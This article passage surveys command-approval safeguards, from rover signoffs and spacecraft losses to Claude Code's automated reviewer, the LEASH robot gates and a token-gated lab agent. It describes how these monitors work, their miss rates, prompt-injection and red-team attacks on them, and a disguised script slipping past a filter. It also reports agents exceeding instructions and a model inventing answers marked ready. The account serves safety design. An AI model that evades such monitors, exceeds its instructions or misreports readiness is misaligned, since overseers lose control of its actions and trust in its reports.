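Cooper describes the training as an apprenticeship. Candidates usually spent several months analysing data from the rovers, then five to eight months shadowing the planner who checks sequences. Their mentors gave them small tasks at first and gradually handed over the whole job. Veteran planners met to decide when a trainee was ready to check sequences alone. Trainees had to gain experience as checkers before they began learning to write sequences, which could take several more months.

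Curiosity's planners earn separate certifications for driving, the arm and sampling, while Verma and colleagues report that every Perseverance rover planner must be certified for both driving and the arm. Perseverance's sampling team also rotates its shifts so that one operator can help plan an activity on the first day, write its commands on the second and examine the results on the third. If the activity fails, that operator helps plan the recovery. This gives operators direct feedback on their own decisions, which an approver who never learns the outcome doesn't get.

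### More than one approver

The International Space Station's payload controllers use a longer chain of permission for critical commands, according to Harris and Simpson's *Human Error and the International Space Station*. The operator asks the Payload Operations Director, who asks the station's Flight Director. With permission from both, the operator enables, selects and verifies the command before sending it. The software then disables the command again so that nobody sends it twice by accident.

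Permissions and verification catch different mistakes. The directors can refuse a command that would interfere with something else on the station. If they approve the right command but the operator selects the wrong one, only verification can catch the error.

Harris and Simpson also report that operators at a similar NASA control centre made 414 errors in 746,790 commands between August 2004 and June 2008, or about one in 1,800. This is a rate per command, so it isn't comparable with JPL's modelled rate for whole command files. In their own reports, the operators cited cognitive overload in 22 percent of the errors, lack of time in 21 percent and complacency in 13 percent, but training or experience in only 2 percent. Self-reports are imperfect evidence of causes, but these suggest that adding a second approver who is equally rushed and overloaded may not help much.

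Hospitals have long used second checks, often having two nurses verify a dose, but the evidence for them is weak. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed the published studies and found too little evidence to conclude that two checkers do better than one. One likely reason is that the second check is seldom independent. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses at a children's hospital and found that one nurse nearly always gave the other information that primed the second check. Double-checking had no clear association with fewer errors where the hospital required it.

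These results suggest that a rule requiring two signatures often produces something weaker than two checks. They don't show that independent checks fail, since the nurses made so few of them. A planner who wants an independent check could ask the colleague to work out where the rover should end up before looking at the sequence.

### The 1,053-tester study

Rover teams prepare for hours before a signoff, while a person supervising an AI agent may get a few seconds for each of a hundred approvals. By default, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, used to approve actions one at a time. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for most individual and team subscribers to "auto mode", in which an automated reviewer takes over most of these approvals.

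Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared human and automated reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

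The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
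| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If an objection from either the people or the automated reviewer had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have blocked 943 dangerous commands (137 + 800 + 6). That is six more than the automated reviewer would have blocked alone, and it raises the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The remaining 110 would have got past both.

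The testers blocked 13.6 percent of all the commands. If they and the reviewer had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed. They blocked only six, or 5 percent. The commands that the reviewer missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

People also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation for the drop, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Shorter sessions wouldn't solve the problem, because people approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

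#### How far the result applies

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want this result. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so a destructive command threatened nothing of theirs. People protecting their own projects might have looked more carefully.

The study also leaves out false blocks. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent, so the 89 percent is impressive only if the reviewer lets ordinary work through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the reviewer blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff.

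Evidence from real use supports the experiment's result but doesn't resolve the experiment's main weaknesses. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

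The result is strong evidence against relying on a stream of quick approvals. It is much weaker evidence about a rover planner's signoff, because the testers had neither months of training nor hours to examine one sequence. To test that kind of signoff, researchers would have to plant mistakes in sequences during realistic rehearsals and count how many the team caught.

### Approving a plan or approving an action

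Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent shows them but only 3 percent of its requests to perform a single action. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that people review plans well and actions badly, or that operators should ask for approval of larger units of work.

The rejection rates alone don't support that conclusion. A plan contains many actions, so it gives the user more to object to. Suppose users objected to 3 percent of actions, each independently of the others, and rejected any plan with at least one such action. They would then reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39 percent, of plans with 16 actions, without being any more attentive.

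Users also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. Someone might prefer a different software library, or realise from the plan that their original request was unclear. Rejecting a plan is often a way of continuing the conversation, whereas a request to run one command interrupts work the user has already agreed to.

Whether people review a plan or a single command probably does matter, though. Someone who reads "delete the old test data, then run the new tests" can compare it with what they wanted, while someone who sees only a deletion command with a long file path first has to work out its purpose. Curiosity's team approved an activity plan before reviewing sequences, which let people judge the goal in terms they understood.

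But an agent may follow a good plan, such as the one above, and still issue a wrong command that deletes the wrong folder. It would be sensible for people to approve the plan and an automated reviewer to check the individual actions, with a person looking again at any action that departs from the plan or is unusually risky. To learn whether people review plans better than single actions, researchers would have to hide the same dangerous step in plans and in single-action prompts and compare how often people caught it.

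### How the automated reviewer works

Auto mode skips review for actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, and for edits inside the user's project, which are easy to reverse. It suspends broad permissions that would let an agent run almost any command without review.

According to Anthropic, in the earlier version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reviewer first made a quick yes-or-no decision on each remaining action, with instructions to block when in doubt. This step alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. When the reviewer decided to block, the model considered the action again and reasoned through it, which reduced false blocks to 0.4 percent but also let more of the dangerous actions through.

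#### What the reviewer receives

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the actions the agent has taken or proposed. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, such as the contents of web pages, because an attacker could have planted instructions in them.

If a user asks an agent to cancel a job and the agent proposes to cancel job 417, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or guessed it, because the reviewer doesn't see search results. Anthropic accepted this limitation to make the reviewer harder to manipulate. It later gave the reviewer some context from more reliable sources, such as whether code would go to a public or private destination and whether a deletion would destroy unsaved work.

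A reviewer for an industrial plant would face the same choice. The command "open valve 12" may be safe or disastrous depending on the pressure behind the valve, so the reviewer needs that reading. It should come directly from the plant's instruments, because the agent's summary could repeat the agent's mistake.

#### What it misses

The earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without intending to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

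This is a failure to judge whether an action was authorized, and knowing more about dangerous commands wouldn't fix it. An agent told to "prepare the tank for maintenance" might likewise propose draining it. A reviewer could know exactly what draining does and still misjudge whether the operator asked for it.

The version that became the default did better on deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, and Apollo then retested it with others that Anthropic never had access to. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic warns against treating 7 percent as the rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

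A second outside test shows little about what the reviewer adds. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents with instructions hidden in material they read, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time even without auto mode, so the reviewer could improve little on that rate.

#### When a person takes over

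After a block, the agent normally looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. In the earlier version, the session ended instead if no user was present. If false blocks happened independently 0.4 percent of the time, the chance of three in a row would be about one in 16 million. In practice false blocks cluster, because an agent often retries something similar, but three in a row are still a good reason to bring in a person.

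Some actions never get approval. If the agent tries to send secrets outside the organisation, for instance, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although it has reported that people review commands badly. The experiment measured routine clicking, and it is reasonable to expect that people catch more when they look carefully at a single important change. But Anthropic has published no catch rate for careful review.

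### LEASH, a reviewer for robots

"Open the gripper" is harmless above an empty table and dangerous when the gripper is holding a knife above someone's hand. To tell the difference, a robot's reviewer needs to know what is around the robot. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, built one that receives the robot's current camera images along with the proposed action. It reviews the robot's work at three points:

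- The task gate reviews the user's instruction before planning starts.
- The action gate reviews each proposed movement or skill before the robot begins it.
- The commit gate reviews the opening of the gripper, or pouring, just before it happens.

At each gate, a fast AI model called Jev gives a safety score from 0 to 1, and LEASH allows the action if the score is above a threshold. Only the task gate can end the task. If either of the other gates rejects an action, the AI model that plans the robot's actions has to propose something else or stop.

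The commit gate exists because conditions can change during a long movement. Dropping a dictionary into a box may be safe when the robot picks it up but unsafe by the time it lets go, if a cat has jumped into the box. Oddly, the threshold is 0.5 for tasks and actions but only 0.3 at the commit gate, which makes approval easier for the operations that are hardest to undo. However, scores from different gates may not be comparable.

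Zhu and colleagues tested LEASH on 92 simulated tasks, running each three times. Human judges counted a run as harmful if it caused damage or probably would have without intervention, for example by carrying a drink over a laptop.

| AI planner | Harmful runs, without LEASH | Harmful runs, with LEASH | Safe successes, without LEASH | Safe successes, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 0% | 78.99% | 80.80% |
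| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 1.45% | 72.10% | 78.62% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 5.80% | 75.00% | 79.71% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | 12.68% | 23.19% | 51.09% |

LEASH reduced harm for every planner without reducing overall success. It added less than 2 percent to the running time of the two planners that Zhu and colleagues timed. GPT-6 Luna remained dangerous partly because it moved the arm unsteadily, and a reviewer that approves a sensible movement can't ensure that the robot carries it out properly.

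#### How much the gates contributed

The reduction measures the combined effect of the gates and the written safety policy that LEASH gives the planner. The gates use the same policy, and Zhu and colleagues did not test the policy without the gates. In simulation, the task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe goals. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, guided by the policy, refused the rest.

The policy also fits the test closely. One of its thirteen rules forbids carrying open containers of liquid over objects that must stay dry, and one group of tasks tests that rule. The results might be worse for hazards that the policy doesn't mention, as RoboGuard's were when other researchers tested it on hazards they chose.

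More than 99.9 percent of the actions that the later gates approved for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were safe, partly because those planners seldom proposed anything harmful. When GPT-6 Luna planned, 25 to 33 unsafe actions got past the action gate, depending on the reviewing model. The robot never carried out the actions that the gates rejected, so nobody knows how many of them would have been safe.

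When a slower reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, checked GPT-6 Astra's plans, safe successes rose to 88.41 percent, again with no harmful runs. Each review took about 20 seconds, which was too slow for a robot that needs ten or more reviews per task. That delay would hardly matter to a rover team with hours to prepare its commands, so the best reviewer may differ between a kitchen robot and a spacecraft.

#### On a physical robot

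Zhu and colleagues also ran 13 tasks once each on a real robot arm. With LEASH, four of the five planners caused no harm. Grok 4.7 caused harm in 5 of its 13 runs, compared with 10 without LEASH. A planner with no harmful runs in 13 could still have a true harm rate of up to about 21 percent.

Some of the safety came from the planners not doing the tasks. None of the four harmless planners managed to move a cleaver around a mannequin's hand or pass over a small knife, and they often declined to move the arm at all, even without LEASH. Refusing is safe on a kitchen counter, but somebody in an industrial plant may need the machine to act.

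The task gate was also less accurate on the real robot than in simulation, probably because the camera images were worse. AI reviewers are weak at visual judgement more generally. Li and colleagues cite a test in which thirteen AI systems judged from images whether a robot had completed its task. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. The test covered finished tasks rather than proposed actions, but judging either depends on recognising what is in the image.

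### People and automated reviewers together

An operator might use an automated reviewer first and then ask a person to approve whatever passes. In Anthropic's experiment, this would have added six catches, but the testers didn't know the reviewer's decisions, so the effect in practice could be better or worse.

It could be better because people would have less to review. If everyone had stayed as alert as the testers were early in a session, and the reviewer's misses had been no harder than other commands, people would have caught about 20 of the 116 instead of 6. These assumptions are generous, and about 96 would still have got through.

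Showing people an automated reviewer's decision could make their own signoff worse because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's judgement over one's own. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had people monitor a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to alert them to an event, they were more likely to miss it than people without the aid. They also followed wrong advice that contradicted their training and other instruments they knew were reliable. A green "approved" label next to a command could have the same effect on the person signing it off. An operator can reduce this risk by asking people to record their own decision before showing them the reviewer's.

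Harris and Simpson describe a related problem at the space station's payload centre. Scripts there send routine series of commands and have eliminated many common errors, but automation can also make operators complacent and less able to respond to unexpected events.

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and equipment that control physical processes, including PLCs. The agencies advise operators to keep people involved in critical decisions and to have a way to run safely if the AI fails. They advise against using large language models to make safety decisions, and they warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills to work without it.

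Achieving the purpose of this advice takes more than keeping a person involved. Anthropic's testers were involved in every decision, and they approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands. An operator also has to decide what the person should check, give them the evidence and time to check it, and occasionally plant a mistake to see whether they catch it.

The warning about lost skills also applies to rover teams. In Cooper's account, people learned to write sequences by first spending months checking sequences written by others. If automated reviewers took over that checking, a team would need another way to train the planners who are supposed to know when those reviewers are wrong.

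## Making sure the approved command is the one executed

A planner's signoff protects a rover only if every command has to pass through the gate and the rover executes exactly the commands that people tested and approved. Otherwise, the rover may run commands that never passed the rule checks, simulation or signoff, even if all three worked correctly.

Both conditions can fail in ordinary ways. A technician might connect a laptop directly to a pump and start it without the control room's checks. An engineer might get approval to run a heater for 30 minutes, then accidentally change 30 to 300 while correcting a typo elsewhere in the file. A standing permission for a whole class of commands, like the broad ones that Claude Code suspends in auto mode, cannot meet the second condition because it covers commands that nobody has written yet.

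### Curiosity's sequence checksum

The Curiosity team can test the second condition with a checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents. Denison and Maimone write in *Improving Sequence Traceability During Testing and Review for the Mars Science Laboratory* that the idea came from a mistake on an earlier rover, Spirit.

On Spirit's 1,237th day on Mars, planners sent it three sequences for its arm but forgot to mark the names as used. The next day, other planners gave the same names to new arm sequences. To save transmission time, the delivery software rejected any sequence that was already on board, so the new files never left Earth and Spirit ran the old ones again. Luckily, an error the day before had left the arm unable to move.

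The reports from Mars were misleading too. Spirit sent back only the name and line number of each command it ran, and software on the ground filled in the details from the new files, so the engineers were reading descriptions of commands that Spirit had never received.

Curiosity's flight software therefore computes a 32-bit checksum from the commands and arguments in each sequence. Any two different sequences have about a one in 4.3 billion chance of sharing a checksum. Curiosity has run more than 76,000 different sequences, so there is about a 50% chance that at least two of them share one. But a mix-up would also require those two to have the same name, which is extremely unlikely.

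A checksum this short protects against accidents but not against a deliberate swap. Someone who prepared 65,000 harmless variants of a sequence and 65,000 harmful ones would probably find a pair, one harmless and one harmful, with the same checksum. A gate that has to withstand an attacker needs a longer checksum and a more secure way of computing it.

#### From the testbed to the rover

Complicated activities, such as a new drilling method, go through repeated trials on a testbed before approval. One drilling attempt used 76 sequences and more than 7,500 commands in an hour and 45 minutes. If a tester corrects one sequence on the testbed and somebody later submits the uncorrected version for flight, reviewers can easily miss the mistake. The flight database prevents changes to a sequence after delivery, but that doesn't help if the team delivered the wrong version.

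Denison created a tool called SENDIT to catch such mistakes. The whole chain works like this:

1. The team runs the activity on the testbed, where the flight software reports the name, version and checksum of every sequence it runs.
2. SENDIT collects these reports and looks up the same names and versions in the flight database.
3. It compiles each database copy as if for transmission and computes its checksum.
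4. It compares the checksums, and also compares the list of tested sequences with the list in the activity's approval document.
5. Reviewers examine every mismatch before they approve the activity.
6. After transmission, the rover computes the checksum of each sequence it received and reports it to Earth. It reports the checksum again when the sequence runs.

SENDIT also flags sequences that are in the approval document but never ran on the testbed. This can happen when a sequence runs only under a condition that never arose during the test.

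Some differences between the tested and flight versions are unavoidable. The testbed lacks Curiosity's nuclear power source, so a sequence that sets power parameters needs different values there. Another sequence reduces the force of the drill's hammering when it is cutting quickly. The team couldn't reliably supply a rock that would trigger this change, so reviewers inspected the sequence by eye instead. The team now routinely writes an explanation for each warning, which takes effort but leaves a record of where the two versions differ.

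Denison and Maimone report that the tool finds problems earlier and saves time. They don't count the problems, and they note that nobody can know whether later checks would have caught a given mistake.

Perseverance's flight software computes the same checksum, and the rover's everyday simulator runs that software, so JPL could probably tell from its records whether the edited plans of December 2025 were the ones it had simulated.

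### One token for one call

On Curiosity, people have to notice a mismatch and act on it, whereas a gate at a Duke University physics laboratory enforces the match automatically. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, that writes and runs code for experiments on trapped ions, which are charged atoms held in a vacuum by electric fields. The code controls lasers, voltages and radio signals, and bad values can damage the apparatus.

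The agent sends each request, known as a tool call, to a program called the safety filter. The filter forwards a call only if it has a valid token, a digital permit tied to that call's exact contents. When the agent submits a script, the filter does the following:

1. It searches the code for known forbidden operations.
2. It runs the script on simulated equipment, on a separate computer, and records every hardware operation.
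3. It compares each operation with limits that the operators have set for that device.
4. If everything is within the limits, it issues a token, which the call uses up when it runs.

If a value exceeds its limit, the filter blocks the call. If the script uses a device with no defined limits, or the simulation gives no clear result, an operator has to decide. Operators also issue tokens by hand for sensitive actions and for instruments that the simulation doesn't cover.

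Wang and colleagues attacked their own system with 1,932 scripts and about 250 other tests. No token worked twice, worked for a different tool, or authorized two simultaneous calls, and approval of a script never applied to a modified version. The filter approved all 631 ordinary calibration scripts in the test, so the true rate of false blocks for similar scripts is unlikely to exceed about 0.5 percent.

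The system does less well on the first condition, because a separate tool that scans the laboratory's files can run a script before the filter reviews it. Wang and colleagues left this path open to keep the agent efficient but plan to close it. Until then, the tokens control only the calls that go through the filter.

The laboratory does not connect the agent to one especially hazardous device, an oven that supplies the atoms. This meets the first condition more reliably than any filter, but a person then has to operate the oven.

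A valid token also guarantees only that the script hasn't changed. The script can still behave differently on the hardware than it did in the simulation. Suppose a script measures the light from an ion and turns a laser up to full power if it detects any. The simulated detector always counts zero, so the simulation would record only the low-power branch. The filter rejects scripts that obviously depend on a measurement, but the tests showed that a disguised dependence could get through.

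### Keeping release away from the generator

The first condition also fails if a generator can release its own output. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (İşcan, 2026) tested an alternative on a small part of setting up a new machine: telling the controller which quantity a sensor measures and which direction counts as positive. If the sign is wrong, a controller that should reduce an error may increase it.

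A small, four-billion-parameter language model read a written requirement and proposed an answer. A separate program, the acceptance layer, released the answer only if it could derive both facts from the text by fixed rules. The model could not trigger the release by reporting that its answer was ready.

The model received 22 tasks that had no correct answer because the requirement was incomplete or contradictory. For 21 of them, it made up an answer and marked it ready, and the acceptance layer rejected all 21.

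The layer also initially rejected 20 of the model's 24 correct answers, then released 18 of those after asking the user for the missing information. It released 83 answers across the 144 tasks, and all 83 were correct. The model contributed very little to this result. When İşcan replaced the model's proposals with blanks, the system released the same 83 answers and asked only four more questions.

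These results depend on a simulated user who always answered correctly. In a separate test with wrong answers, the layer released 169 of 431 faulty combinations, or 39 percent. If a requirement doesn't mention the sign, the layer can't catch a user who gets it wrong. İşcan also used the answer key to decide when to ask a question, so the user never had a chance to invent an answer to an impossible task. The test used only text, with no hardware.

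The 21 rejections are still good evidence for separating the two roles, since a model that could release its own answers would have released all 21. But the separation doesn't protect the machine from false information that the acceptance layer has to accept without checking.

### When an approval should expire

Suppose an operator approves a command to add 400 litres to a 1,000-litre tank that contains 500 litres. Before the command runs, another job adds 300 litres. The command has not changed and its checksum still matches, but it would now overfill the tank by 200 litres. Computer security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

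An approval can include the condition it depends on ("only if the tank holds 600 litres or less"), which the system checks when the command runs, as an interlock would. A time limit on the approval is the simplest remedy, but it is less safe. An hour, for example, is too long for a tank that other jobs can fill in ten minutes, and needlessly short for a rover that stays parked overnight.

The limits can change after a script is approved, just as the machine can. To save time, the trapped-ion filter keeps a record of each script that has passed and issues a new token without another simulation if the agent resubmits exactly the same script. Suppose a script sets a laser to 70 percent power when the limit is 80 percent. If the operators later lower the limit to 50 percent, the filter would still approve the script. The filter doesn't detect the change, so the operators have to cancel the stored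 approval by hand.

Wang and colleagues chose this design because simulating every script again after each change would be impractical during routine tuning. A compromise would be to tie each stored approval to the limits the script was checked against. Lowering the laser's limit would then cancel approvals only for scripts that use that laser. Tokens issued by operators need similar care, because some allow a call to run several times and the apparatus may change between runs.

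Expiry matters most for files that a team uses repeatedly. An average Curiosity plan contains 98 sequences, only 36 of them unique to that plan, so most of a day's sequences rely partly on earlier checks. *Command Errors* supports reusing files because a team can check a file thoroughly once and more lightly after that. But the approval should state the conditions in which the file is safe. A reusable file also can't contain fixed dates and times, so the ground system or the spacecraft has to calculate the timing for each use.

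A software update can invalidate an approval even if the machine and its surroundings stay the same. After Curiosity received new flight software in April 2023, its team had to replace several reusable drilling sequences already on board.

### Three lost spacecraft

In 1988 the Soviet Union lost the Phobos 1 probe on its way to Mars. Prokop, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, attributes the loss to an erroneous command that controllers sent unchecked. In the usual account, a computer normally checked every command before transmission, but it was out of order and a controller sent the command without waiting for the repair. If that is right, the transmitter could send commands that the computer had not checked.

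Prokop examined 55 software failures, mostly in aerospace, and traced 11 percent to commands or other operator input and 16 percent to stored data. He recommends validating both with special care before use. The next two losses involved both, because operators sent each spacecraft bad data to store.

#### Hitomi

Japan's space agency, JAXA, launched the X-ray telescope Hitomi in February 2016. According to JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), the satellite had a long boom that changed its mass distribution when extended, so the operators had to update several settings. Eight days after launch, they decided to update the thruster settings too, which was not in the written plan.

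An operator at a support company copied the new numbers by hand from one program into another. The second program needed positive numbers, but the operator was new to this job, had no manual, and copied six minus signs. JAXA gives a simplified example of what happened when the satellite then needed to turn in the negative direction around one axis:

| Firing time (relative units) | Thruster 1 | Thruster 2 | Thruster 3 | Thruster 4 |
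|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct settings | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| With the minus signs | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| After the fuel-saving step | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

To save fuel, the software subtracts the smallest firing time from all four. Here the smallest is −100, so each time rises by 100. Thrusters 1 and 3 then fire instead of 2 and 4, which turns the satellite the wrong way.

The company had a simulator for checking new settings. One operator asked another to run it, but only orally and without explaining that this change required it, so nobody ran the simulation. The next step didn't require a simulation result, and JAXA ordered the upload without noticing that it was missing.

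The faulty settings did no harm for almost four weeks. Then, on 26 March, Hitomi's control system wrongly calculated that the satellite was rotating, and its attempt to correct this made the satellite rotate. Hours later, it switched to a protective mode that used the thrusters. By JAXA's reconstruction, the thrusters made the satellite spin faster until its solar panels and boom broke off.

JAXA criticizes the lack of a defined process for confirming a check's result before moving to the next step. It also suggests considering whether to prepare such settings before launch. A gate like the trapped-ion filter would have blocked the upload because it had no token, and even a simple check that rejected negative numbers would have caught all six errors.

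The loss of Hitomi also shows that the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, since the spacecraft's settings differed from the correct ones by six minus signs. *Command Errors* suggests that a team may be able to skip some checks when an approved file changes only slightly. That is reasonable if the team can show that the change leaves the rest of the file valid.

#### Mars Global Surveyor

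NASA lost contact with Mars Global Surveyor in November 2006, after ten years of operation. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) traces the loss to an attempt to correct a harmless discrepancy. The spacecraft had two control systems, each with a setting for where to point its main antenna in an emergency, and operators had updated the two settings with slightly different precision. In June 2006 the team sent a correction but specified the wrong memory addresses.

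The correction overwrote two other pieces of data, which disabled the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the antenna's emergency direction. Five months later, a command to move the panels drove one of them against its mechanical stop. The spacecraft's software registered the panel as stuck and turned the spacecraft to an emergency orientation, which exposed a battery to the Sun. The battery overheated, the software misclassified this as overcharging and cut the charging short, and both batteries were probably flat within 12 hours. The antenna was pointing away from Earth, so the controllers couldn't see what was happening.

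NASA's review board found that the team had followed its existing procedures, but that these were inadequate to catch the errors. Nothing suggests that the transmitted file differed from the approved one. Completing every check and sending the approved file is not enough if the file contains a mistake the checks don't cover.

The November panel command would presumably have been safe before June, because the limits would have stopped the panel in time. The board found that the team should have periodically checked that the spacecraft's settings still suited its condition. A memory readout had revealed the original discrepancy, so another one after the correction would probably have revealed the damage, and the team had five months to do one.

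According to NASA's summary, the board's ten recommendations aimed to strengthen procedures, correct weaknesses in spacecraft design, and keep cost-cutting late in long missions from adding too much risk. Mars Global Surveyor had lost staff and funding over the years, but the board found no direct evidence that these cuts caused the accident.

The June correction also shows the value of unique and clear command identifiers, a top recommendation of the JPL review summarized in NASA's *Uplink Command Errors* (2005). An instruction to write a number to a memory address has no descriptive name from which a reviewer can see what it will change. A command called SET_EMERGENCY_ANTENNA_ANGLE, designed to write only to that setting, could not have disabled the panel limits.

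Identifiers also have to stay unique, as Spirit's planners found when they reused old names for new sequences. The other top recommendation was to train flight teams periodically in command procedures. On Mars Global Surveyor, the board found excellent training methods for some operations jobs but not all.

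## Limits enforced during execution

An execution limit acts on measurements taken while the machine is running, whereas a gate has to rely on predictions because it checks the command sequence beforehand. In the earlier example of the 1,000-litre tank, a float switch that closes the inlet valve at 950 litres would prevent the overflow, even if nobody noticed that the approval was out of date.

The switch has to trip early enough for the valve to close in time. If liquid enters at 5 litres a second and the valve takes 4 seconds to close, up to 20 more litres can flow in after the switch trips, so a limit of 990 litres would be too high. Unlike an interlock that checks the level when somebody requests the filling, an execution limit keeps checking until the job ends.

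### Safe states on spacecraft and in plants

A machine that stops partway through a job needs a safe state, which it can reach by itself and hold without harm until someone intervenes. For the tank, this is a closed valve, and for a rover on firm ground, it is standing still.

A spacecraft in flight can't stop, so its fault protection, the onboard functions that detect and respond to faults, can put it into a "safe mode". *Command Errors* describes safe modes that point the spacecraft at Earth so engineers can communicate with it, or at the Sun so its solar panels can recharge the batteries.

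Fault protection doesn't catch every bad command. *Command Errors* lists wrong manoeuvre inputs and wrong observation times among the errors that fault protection can't catch. An engine that burns too long may stay within every temperature and pressure limit but still send the spacecraft to the wrong place. A safe mode can also do damage if it relies on bad data, as Hitomi's did.

Safety instrumented systems in hazardous plants have their own sensors, logic, and valves or switches, so that one fault can't disable both them and the ordinary controller. Suppose a tank's controller fails once in ten years in a way that would cause an overflow, and the safety system fails to respond one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the tank will overflow about once in 1,000 years. But if the two systems share a level sensor, and that sensor causes one in ten of the controller's failures,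 the tank will overflow about once in 92 years.

A separate safety system can also fail without anyone noticing, because it does nothing in normal operation. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a tank's level gauge stuck during filling, and the independent high-level switch didn't work either. Petrol overflowed and exploded. Plants therefore have to test their safety systems regularly.

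### Perseverance's driving limits

On Perseverance the separation is weaker, because the driving software also runs many of the checks on the drive. Verma and colleagues report that while the rover moves, the software checks for dozens of possible faults eight times a second and for several others about once per metre. At AutoNav's average speed of 98 metres an hour, the rover moves about 3 millimetres between the faster checks.

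When the software detects a fault, it blocks further driving commands until a command clears the fault. Many of these stops are routine. Planners set a cut-off time for every drive to leave room for later science and radio contact, and most AutoNav drives are meant to run until that time. The command sequence then clears the fault automatically. Planners also adjust the limits on the rover's tilt, heading and suspension angles for each drive, based on the terrain and simulation results.

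By October 2022, after 562 sols (Martian days), the team had planned 169 drives. The rover completed 148 of them, and 15 ended with an unexpected fault. The other six never started, for reasons unrelated to driving. The unexpected faults had varied causes:

| Cause of the stop | Drives |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent commands or results in the driving software | 4 |
| Too much wheel slip | 3 |
| Suspension angle, tilt or heading outside its limit | 4 |
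| Other, including the race condition that rebooted the rover | 4 |

These figures don't show how many accidents the limits prevented, because the rover stopped before anyone could see whether an accident would happen. Some stops had little to do with the terrain. A known software bug, which JPL fixed in late 2021, caused several of the stops in the first row. After an unnecessary stop, the rover usually misses the rest of the day's drive, which is a small loss if the alternative is getting stuck.

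### Raising a limit after it stops the rover

Slip is the share of the wheels' motion that fails to move the rover. At 60 percent slip, wheels that turn far enough to cover a metre move the rover only 40 centimetres. Perseverance measures slip using visual odometry, which compares camera images to work out how far the rover has actually moved.

On sol 548, the rover set out on a 200-metre drive with a slip limit of 60 percent. It stopped after 20 metres, when slip reached 65.5 percent on a sandy ripple. The stop surprised the team because the rover had crossed the same spot four months earlier with much less slip.

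One wheel was already at the crest, so the team tried again on sol 551 with the limit raised to 90 percent. The rover stopped again, this time because its average slip over 1.5 metres had reached 78 percent and triggered a separate limit. It had advanced until its other front wheel was next to the crest, and the team decided to continue forward instead of backing away. On sol 555, with all the slip limits set for high-slip ground, the rover crossed the ripple with a peak slip of 78 percent and drove 237 metres in all.

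The team had reason to raise the 60 percent limit after it stopped the rover, because the figure was a default for most drives, not a measured point at which the rover gets stuck. The first stop gave the team time to examine the tracks, slip measurements and wheel positions, which nobody could have done from Earth while the rover was moving. For the second attempt, the team also kept the limit on average slip, which stopped the rover before it had slipped for long.

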